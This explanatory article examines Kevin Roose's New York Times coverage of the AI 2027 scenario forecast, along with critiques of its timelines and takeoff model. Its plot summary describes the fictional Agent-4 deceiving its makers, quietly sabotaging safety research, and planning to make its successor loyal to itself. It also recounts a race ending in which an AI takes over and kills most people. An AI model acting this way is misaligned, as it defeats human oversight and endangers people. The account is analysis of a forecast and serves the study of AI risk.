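# Kevin Roose's New York Times article on AI 2027: "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead"

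## What did the article tell its readers about AI 2027?

The New York Times published "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead", by its technology columnist Kevin Roose, on 3 April 2025. The article covers AI 2027, a scenario forecast that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, released the same day. A scenario forecast describes the future as one concrete sequence of events, chosen from many possible ones. In this one, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until, around the end of 2027, its systems surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. The quotations from Roose below come from the full syndicated copy in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

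Roose already knew the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo left in April 2024, one of several safety-minded staff whose departures Fortune (2024) reported that spring. Two months later, Roose (2024) reported the complaints of a group of current and former employees in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘reckless’ Race for Dominance*. In a passage reprinted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they objected that the company put profits and growth first and had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it. Kokotajlo told Roose that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there", meaning the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

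Roose had made his own forecast and already partly agreed with AI 2027 when he covered it for the Times. In a March 2025 column, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", he expected one or more companies to claim AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027". Elmer-DeWitt's *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence* singles out that sentence, and AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the column in its critique of the industry's talk about AGI.

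Kokotajlo and four others signed the scenario, and the AI Futures Project's website for *AI 2027* (2025) gives their backgrounds. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Romeo Dean was finishing a joint bachelor's and master's degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to make the text readable. Lifland later said on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Larsen and Lifland himself worked on nearly everything, Dean did the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts. Lifland dated his first draft to early 2024, slightly earlier than Roose's account implies.

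The AI 2027 team wrote the story in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also published five research supplements, on timelines, takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence), computing power, the goals AIs might acquire, and security.

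### Science fiction, rigorously researched

Roose opened with a scene set in 2027, in which Chinese spies have stolen American AI secrets, the White House is rushing to retaliate, and engineers at a leading lab have found that their models are starting to deceive them. All of this comes from the scenario, where the theft happens in February 2027 and the deception comes to light in September. Roose did not say whose vision it was until the second paragraph. He then gave the central claim in Kokotajlo's words, that AI systems would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", which was earlier than the authors' median estimates.

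He pointed to two earlier forecasts, which he described as manifestos. "Machines of Loving Grace" was a 14,000-word essay from 2024 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had found many readers in policy circles. Kokotajlo's group instead wrote what Roose called "essentially, a piece of rigorously researched science fiction", with the group's best guesses as plot points.

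The comparison with Amodei was more apt than Roose indicated. By June 2027 in the scenario, the fictional company has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is Amodei's phrase. In a footnote, AI 2027 praises Amodei's essay and then teases him for telling people who expect even faster change to "touch grass".

"Rigorously researched science fiction" is a fair label, but readers had to take "rigorously researched" on trust. Roose told them that the group had spent nearly a year honing hundreds of predictions and had then brought in Alexander to turn the forecast into a narrative. He did not say what the research consisted of or mention that it was publicly available.

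### How far to believe the forecasters

Roose next considered whether to believe the group, starting with reasons for doubt. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had read the report and was not impressed. Roose himself called some of the group's views "extreme". Kokotajlo had told him the year before that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Kokotajlo and Lifland both had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Roose described the movement as a source of dire warnings about AI.

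The article then gave reasons to take the forecast seriously. Some of Silicon Valley's largest companies were planning for a world beyond AGI. Many predictions about AI that once sounded crazy had come true, including the prediction that a machine would pass the Turing Test by conversing like a human. Kokotajlo had also made AI forecasts before, in a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like".

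Most of these points are little evidence of whether AI will automate programming in 2027. Readers learn from the 70% figure and the Effective Altruist ties what sort of people the authors are and what they fear. The companies' plans show that belief in AGI extends well beyond activists, though the companies also have something to sell. The Turing Test is one success chosen after the fact, with no count of the failures. The choice of outside voices was also lopsided. Roose quoted one expert, a critic, although the scenario's website carried a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist.

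The 2021 post is the only real test of forecasting skill on the list. Many of its predictions were right and many were wrong. Roose gave it a sentence or two, saying that a number of the predictions "proved prescient", without giving an example or mentioning the wrong ones.

Kokotajlo wrote the post in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, as a year-by-year story of what AI would do next. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) wrote that "He got it all right", but then qualified this. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while Kokotajlo had predicted mid-2024. AI beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted. The wave of AI-written propaganda he expected did not happen.

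Collier (2026) assessed Kokotajlo's earlier predictions more fully in an interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and called them "frighteningly accurate". He had foreseen training runs costing $100 million, models that write notes to themselves before answering (now known as chain of thought), and "bureaucracies" of models that call on one another and check one another's work, which resemble today's agent systems. He had also named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant. But he overestimated how quickly new chip factories would open, expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, when it got worse, and predicted that the internet would split into separate partisan systems. He was right that agents would arrive in 2025, but he thought labs would train language models on games, and they used coding, mathematics and web research problems instead.

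Neither grader was independent. Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027, and Collier went through the post with Kokotajlo, who wrote it, although he conceded many errors. The post's correct predictions are mostly about what language models would be able to do and how people would build them, while its errors are more often about politics and factories. That should matter for AI 2027, whose later chapters are full of espionage, elections and robot production. Kokotajlo disagrees with part of this reading. He told Collier that, if anything, he had underestimated how far AI would spread, because he forecast hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and there are now billions. But he accepted that AI 2027 should be harder to get right, because it passes through more technological transitions than the earlier post. "Prescient" was therefore a fair description of the 2021 post, but it is much less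 useful as a guide to how readers should treat AI 2027.

### Four abbreviations on a whiteboard

A week before publication, Roose visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at Constellation, a Berkeley co-working space where several AI safety organisations have desks. Kokotajlo wrote "SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI" on the whiteboard. This is the most informative passage in the article, because the whole forecast is structured around these four milestones. Their definitions and exact dates appear in the portion of the scenario that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission.

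| Milestone | Definition in AI 2027 | Date as Roose reported it | Date in the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies | Early 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | Mid-2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | Late 2027 or early 2028 | November 2027 |
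| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | "A short hop" later | December 2027 |

Roose reported the sequence accurately and explained the idea behind it, that AI good enough to do AI research will build better AI. He did not explain how AI 2027's authors got from that idea to gaps of a few months between stages. For each gap, they estimated how long humans alone would need to cross it and how much AI would speed them up. They thought humans alone would need about 3.5 years, or 42 months, to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. They also thought a superhuman coder would make research on algorithms go 5 times as fast as it would without AI, and that this speed-up would rise exponentially to 25 times by the time the gap closed. Averaged over the crossing, that gives 42 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 4.2 months. The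 authors gave a median of about 4 months, and the scenario allows five.

So the forecast on the whiteboard depends heavily on the multipliers, and halving both would double the gap. The authors considered all of these numbers highly uncertain and thought that progress through 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Roose's readers saw the arrows without the assumptions behind them, so they could hardly have known which number to dispute.

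After the whiteboard scene, Roose called the scenario fantastical and wrote that today's AI tools "can barely order a burrito on DoorDash without getting stuck". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same weakness that Roose raised against it. On the first page of the story, companies advertise agents that users can tell to "order me a burrito on DoorDash". The chapter is titled "Stumbling Agents", and its agents are unreliable and bungle tasks in hilarious ways. Roose did add that Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected such blind spots to shrink quickly.

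### OpenBrain and its agents

In Roose's short summary of the plot, OpenBrain, a composite of the leading American labs, builds Agent-1. Agent-1 automates much of the company's engineering and helps to build Agent-2, a more capable researcher. By late 2027, Agent-4 is making a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week "and threatens to go rogue".

Roose left out Agent-3, and so didn't show how the plot matches the stages on the whiteboard. Agent-3 is the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it in March 2027, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Agent-4 is the superhuman researcher, and its successor Agent-5, which Roose also left out, is the superintelligence. The speed-up in algorithmic research rises from 1.5 times with Agent-1 in early 2026 to 3 times with Agent-2, 4 and later 10 times with Agent-3, and about 50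 times with Agent-4 in September 2027.

"Threatens to go rogue" probably also gave readers the wrong picture. It suggests a breakout, but *AI 2027* says explicitly that Agent-4 has no reason to attempt one. In the scenario, the problem comes from training. OpenBrain rewards its AIs for succeeding at difficult tasks but can check their honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 ends up wanting to advance research and gain influence, and treats its makers' rules as an annoying constraint. It keeps doing its job while quietly sabotaging the safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

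OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this and circulates a memo. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to The New York Times, and the headline reads "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Roose's article does not mention his newspaper's role in the scenario. He had reported a similar but milder story in June 2024, with Kokotajlo as one of the insiders.

### 2030, and the endings Roose left out

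Roose wrote that the scenario ends in late 2027. He asked Kokotajlo what would come after, and whether life in 2030 would still be recognisable. Kokotajlo said he wasn't sure. If things went well, he said, most people's lives might be much the same, with "special economic zones" nearby where robot factories made everything they needed. If things went badly, he said, "Maybe the sky would be filled with pollution, and the people would be dead?"

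Roose ended with his own assessment. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he noted the risks of dramatising a forecast and doubted that superhuman AI coders would pick up every other skill or that progress would run smoothly. He still concluded that "this kind of forecasting is worth doing", because if powerful AI really is near, people will need to start imagining some very strange futures.

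AI 2027 has two endings, and both run to 2030 and beyond. They share one storyline until late 2027, which may explain why the article mistakenly says the scenario ends then. In October 2027, a joint committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials has to decide what to do about Agent-4, and the website asks the reader to choose an ending.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the American government. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and robots. In 2029 the two countries' AIs, both secretly pursuing their own goals, broker a peace treaty and hand power to a joint successor, Consensus-1. By 2030 the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. In mid-2030 Consensus-1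 decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing their thoughts, questions them separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts Agent-4 down. The company replaces it with Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English, so researchers can read its reasoning. The President shuts down the rival American projects and moves most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. By April 2028 a descendant, Safer-4, is superintelligent and, luckily, on humanity's side. A treaty with China follows, poverty disappears, and in 2030 the AIs help stage a bloodless coup that brings elections to China. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee that controls the AIs ever gives up its power.

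Kokotajlo's answers to Roose about how AI could go well or badly draw on AI 2027, though they sound improvised, and the bad one sounds especially offhand. The pollution and dead people in his bad outcome summarize the scenario's race ending, and the economic zones he mentioned appear in both endings. His good outcome was tamer than AI 2027's good ending, which has a US-led world government and people settling the solar system.

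Lifland later told AXRP that the group wrote two endings to show what success might look like and which decisions would separate it from failure, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. He said they tried for some time to write a slowdown that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not make the politics believable.

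The article told readers who led the project, what it predicted for 2027 and in what order, and that a sympathetic reporter had reservations. It did not mention Larsen, Dean or the supplements. Without Dean and the supplements, the forecast looked like the work of two men with a whiteboard and a hired writer. In fact, Alexander was a volunteer, and anyone could check the computing and security estimates. The article also did not say that the story's outcome depends on a human decision, made by a two-vote margin in either branch. On the website, the authors call slowing down the better choice, but they do not recommend the rest of either branch, and they warn that the happier one rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

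## How fast did the authors expect AI to advance, and were the doubts about speed right?

Roose wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence "in the next two to three years", which in April 2025 meant between spring 2027 and spring 2028. In The Star's copy of the article, Kokotajlo gives the date as "the end of 2027 or so". The authors thought only that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, but a reader would take both statements to mean that they thought it would probably have happened by then.

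The most likely year is the mode of a forecast. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as in this invented example:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025–26 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
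| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later or never | 37% | |

The mode of this forecast is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Someone with this forecast could honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still bet at two-to-one odds that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

Real forecasts had this shape. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that forecasts on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. Surprises tend to delay a project more than they speed it up. Kokotajlo and colleagues illustrated this with a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Each probably won't happen, so a story built from likely next steps includes none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one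 is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" for this reason, and predicted that people would later look back on it as too fast.

The scenario matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, Lifland told AXRP. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. The group kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and, as Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median forecasts for AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. They defined AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland gave only a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario.

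"Two to three years" was about right for Kokotajlo but badly wrong for Lifland, who was also in the room and whose median was about six years away. Kokotajlo later wrote that he had told Roose during the interview about his somewhat longer timelines and the difference between median and mode. If so, Roose could have prevented the misunderstanding with one more sentence. But the date came from Kokotajlo, who said "we predict" and named the end of 2027. He and his co-authors put the year in the title and the later median in a footnote, and they added a plain explanation to the introduction only on 22 November 2025. It seems fair to blame them for most of the confusion and Roose for repeating it.

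### Would a superhuman coder learn everything else?

Roose was not convinced that superhuman coders would "automatically pick up the other skills" needed for general intelligence, and he was wary of predictions that AI progress would hit no major bottlenecks.

AI 2027's authors gave only a 15% chance that a superhuman coder would automatically also be a superhuman researcher. They relied much more on skills carrying over in the last step, from AI research to every other kind of mental work, guessing that an AI extremely good at AI research would transfer many of its skills.

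When a reader complained that this step was under-argued, Lifland gave two reasons for it. An AI that can pursue long projects in many different situations probably has general skills that work elsewhere, and an AI that learns from very little data can quickly pick up what a new field requires. He then conceded that the supplement had not justified the step thoroughly because "we didn't get around to it", so Roose had picked out one of the least defended parts of the forecast.

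Lifland also argued that the gap between coding and fuzzier work is smaller than it looks. AI companies can train a model on short coding tasks because a computer can check the answers. A coding project that takes a person months is often vague, with few intermediate results to check, so an AI that can handle it must already have overcome the main obstacle to learning other fuzzy skills. This argument makes the steps after a superhuman coder easier, but it also makes the coder itself harder to build. As the software engineer Steve Newman observed in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, such a coder would be something close to an AGI, and people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help.

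### Amdahl's law and the slowest step

Newman had already developed the objection about bottlenecks in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Amdahl's law comes from computing. If a share f of a job gets no faster and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s). However large s becomes, the total speedup can't exceed 1/f. If 90% of a job becomes a thousand times faster and the other 10% doesn't change, the whole job goes only 9.9 times faster.

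This matters because AI 2027 needs enormous speed-ups. Its authors estimated that, without AI's help or more computing power, people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 years to get from there to superintelligence. They fitted the 95 years into the story by having AI speed research up 250 times at the start of that stage and 2,000 times at the end. If the speed-up rises exponentially in between, the stage takes about two months. Even a small share of work that AI can't speed up would change that a great deal:

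| Share of the work that AI does not speed up | Limit on the total speed-up | Time for the 95-year stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 250 rising to 2,000 times, as the authors assumed | About 2 months |
| 1% | 100 times | At least 11 months |
| 4% | 25 times | At least 3.8 years |
| 10% | 10 times | At least 9.5 years |

Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave no real help with ten of them, those ten would make up at least 1% of the work, limiting the overall speedup to 100 times. He thought AI would probably fail to help with some activities, because building a model also involves collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs, and specialised fields may each need their own methods.

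The authors had anticipated part of this, arguing that an AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research even if each experiment took as long as before. Newman accepted that one skill can sometimes make up for another, but doubted that this would work for every bottleneck, especially at 2,000 times the usual pace.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered Newman in the comments. AI 2027 defines a superhuman AI researcher as better than the best people at the whole job, including whichever task would otherwise hold it back, so an AI that is still useless at ten necessary activities hasn't reached the milestone. Such a researcher would also think about 30 times faster than a person. Even if it were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, the limit would rise from 100 times to 3,000.

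Greenblatt thought the serious bottleneck was computing power. An experiment that needs a month on a company's chips still needs a month however fast the researcher thinks. To get around this, AI would have to learn far more from each experiment. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as effectively as the median one, and that an AI twice as far above the best employee as the best is above the median would bring a further hundredfold gain. This extends a rough guess about people well beyond human ability, and Greenblatt presented it as the question to settle.

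Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed Greenblatt's reply, and Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would hold back progress once AI reached each milestone. Newman added that, with the milestones defined so broadly, he might now expect them to take longer to reach. This was the right response, because Greenblatt had shown that Newman was using the wrong definition, but not that the forecast was right. Greenblatt himself thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high and its estimates of how long unaided humans would take were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a slower takeoff than the one in AI 2027.

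### Slower than the story, then closer to it

In February 2026, two of the scenario's authors estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They raised this to about 75% in a July update. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them.

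Individual results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the authors had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, on which the whole forecast depends. The authors scored its pace at 17% of what they had predicted. When Newman pointed this out on his blog, Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo replied that the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and that it had grown about as quickly as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

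The authors gave these grades to their own forecast, though the SWE-bench and revenue figures are easy to check. For 2025, the grades support Roose's doubt about smooth progress, because AI improved quickly but more slowly than in the story.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's burrito-ordering agents, and judged that they had arrived on schedule and struggled to gain widespread use. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia.

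Roose's burrito remark was accurate when he wrote it but soon became outdated, at least as a guide to what AI could do with software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. It also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence against Roose's doubt about skills beyond coding, though most of METR's tasks are still in software.

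### The medians move out and back

The authors' forecasts followed the same course. For AGI in the strict sense, the AI Futures Project gives these medians up to January 2026. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
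| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later, partly because he had corrected errors in the group's timelines model. Kokotajlo did the same in August after a conversation with Greenblatt. That month, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate but had brought no very large jumps, although companies had greatly scaled up their training.

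In spring 2026 the evidence began to support shorter forecasts. METR's time horizons kept growing fast, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. In August the group shortened its forecasts slightly. It also announced that its forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown, so the new dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

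The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AGI in the strict sense would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The dates Roose attributed to the authors in April 2025 fit their views much better now than they did then.

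Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They called their explanations for the miss preliminary, and a forecast that moves this far in three months could move back. Still, AI's effect on the speed of progress, the quantity that had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February, was now ahead of it at one company, Anthropic.

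Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Newman had warned of this pattern, in which automating a large part of the work barely changes the overall pace. A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, so the October report may already be out of date.

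Roose's worry about bottlenecks therefore looks more justified for 2025 than for late 2026, but the question is unsettled. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed on much the same point that Greenblatt had raised in April 2025. Erdil doubted that better AIs could keep getting far more research out of a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of work was 2040, but he expected AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots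 that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

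## Was AI 2027 ungrounded storytelling?

Ali Farhadi of the Allen Institute for AI, the only outside expert in Roose's article, said he was "all for projections and forecasts", but that AI 2027 didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence", or in how AI was really evolving. The article, as The Star reprinted it, gives neither his reasons nor a reply from the authors, so readers couldn't tell whether he objected to the dates, the methods or the fiction. Farhadi doesn't seem to have published a longer critique. Events in 2025 partly supported his remark about how AI was evolving, but events in 2026 mostly didn't. His remark about scientific evidence is harder to judge, because it could mean several things.

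Roose wrote that critics might argue that fictional AI stories are "better at spooking people than educating them". He himself warned that dramatised predictions can turn into "apocalyptic fantasies" and can miss "more boring outcomes", such as AI that mostly behaves well and causes little trouble. He presented these as general risks and didn't say whether AI 2027 had avoided them. AI 2027 does leave out the boring outcomes, since the leading AI turns against its makers in 2027 in both endings.

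### Eight long shots

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, turned this worry about drama into an argument about probability. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that AGI is near, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thought it relied on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting. He compared it to an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail makes the description more convincing because it fits Linda, but it also makes the description less probable.

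A scenario piles up details like this for dozens of pages. If every step has to happen and the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply:

| Chance of each step | Four steps | Eight steps | Sixteen steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

Marcus supposed that the AI 2027 scenario needs eight breakthroughs or decisions. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and calculated that the chance of all eight happening was about one in 26 billion.

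The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure and on the assumption that the steps are independent, which Marcus made for simplicity. The steps in AI 2027 depend heavily on one another. A company that has a superhuman coder is much more likely to get a superhuman researcher than a company that doesn't, and spies are more likely to steal a model once it is valuable. The calculation should therefore use the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has a 20% chance, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 4% chance. These numbers are invented, as Marcus's were, but they give a result about a billion times higher than his.

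The calculation also applies only to the exact story. Marcus applied it to the end of the darker branch, where by 2035 the AI keeps human-like creatures as contented pets. That future is surely very unlikely, but people could lose control of AI in many other ways. Lifland told AXRP that the group tried to get the main points right and then filled in details they considered improbable. For instance, they put the chance of the AI acquiring the specific goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

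Some of Marcus's other objections were weaker. He wrote that the authors gave no estimates for other scenarios, but their timelines supplement gives a spread of dates for the superhuman coder. Marcus called the supplement "thoughtful" and pointed out that all three sets of forecasts in it left some chance of the coder arriving after 2050. Only one gave even odds of it arriving by 2027. So some of the best evidence against treating the story as likely was on the authors' own website, though few readers of the story would look for it there.

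Marcus also dismissed the technology behind Agent-3 as "science fiction mumbo jumbo". Part of it is "neuralese", in which a model passes itself long strings of numbers instead of written notes. Researchers at Meta had published an early version in 2024. Another part is a loop in which a model works on a problem at length and its successor learns to reach the same answer quickly. Google DeepMind's Go programs had improved in much this way. Marcus had a stronger point when he said that nobody had shown how to make such methods work outside fields like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. He also faulted AI 2027 for ignoring the field's record of missed deadlines, such as the driverless cars promised for 2017. That record is a good reason to add time to any AI forecast, but it doesn't establish how much to add. Marcus's own estimate, that the scenario was too early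 "by years if not decades", looks much less likely to be right now than it did in 2025.

The authors argue that a detailed story lets readers object to particular steps. Lifland said that others had talked about AI takeover in general terms without playing it through. The group also held a contest for rival scenarios. This defence has held up fairly well, because people have been able to grade AI 2027 line by line, which nobody could do with a warning that AI may be dangerous. But Lifland also said that a scenario makes the subject feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does, and Marcus objects to exactly this effect. Even if specialists correct a story, it can still leave everyone else with too strong an impression, especially if they don't read the corrections. Printing a probability next to the story would have helped, but neither the opening of the website nor Roose's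 article did this.

Marcus partly approved of frightening people into action, but he worried that it would backfire, because stories of imminent AGI help AI companies raise money and stories of a race with China help hawks in both countries. He offered no evidence that AI 2027 had done either. Even if it had, that would be a reason to regret publishing the forecast but wouldn't affect whether it was sound.

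### A curve that reaches infinity

Marcus mostly didn't address the calculations behind AI 2027. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) went through the code of the timelines supplement and found serious problems in it.

The supplement uses two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, and titotal concentrated on the simpler one. That method starts from METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The supplement sets this at 15 minutes in early 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland then chose ten years as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, while Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of the supplement, chose a month and a half.

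The crucial assumption is how the doubling time changes. AI 2027 gave 45% of the weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 45. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value.

To see how odd this is, suppose that AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so the times to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, before counting any help from AI in research, would be:

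| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

In the model, making AI 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by about eight months. A Reddit user had tried the same change in AI 2027's full simulation, which also includes slower kinds of growth. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

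About six months later, the AI Futures Project replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily AI improves depends on how capable it already is. Under that rule, starting from 15 nanoseconds would add about 160 years to the forecast. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each took 5% less time, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. The original model treated the 10% as certain, though Lifland added uncertainty about it in a later version.

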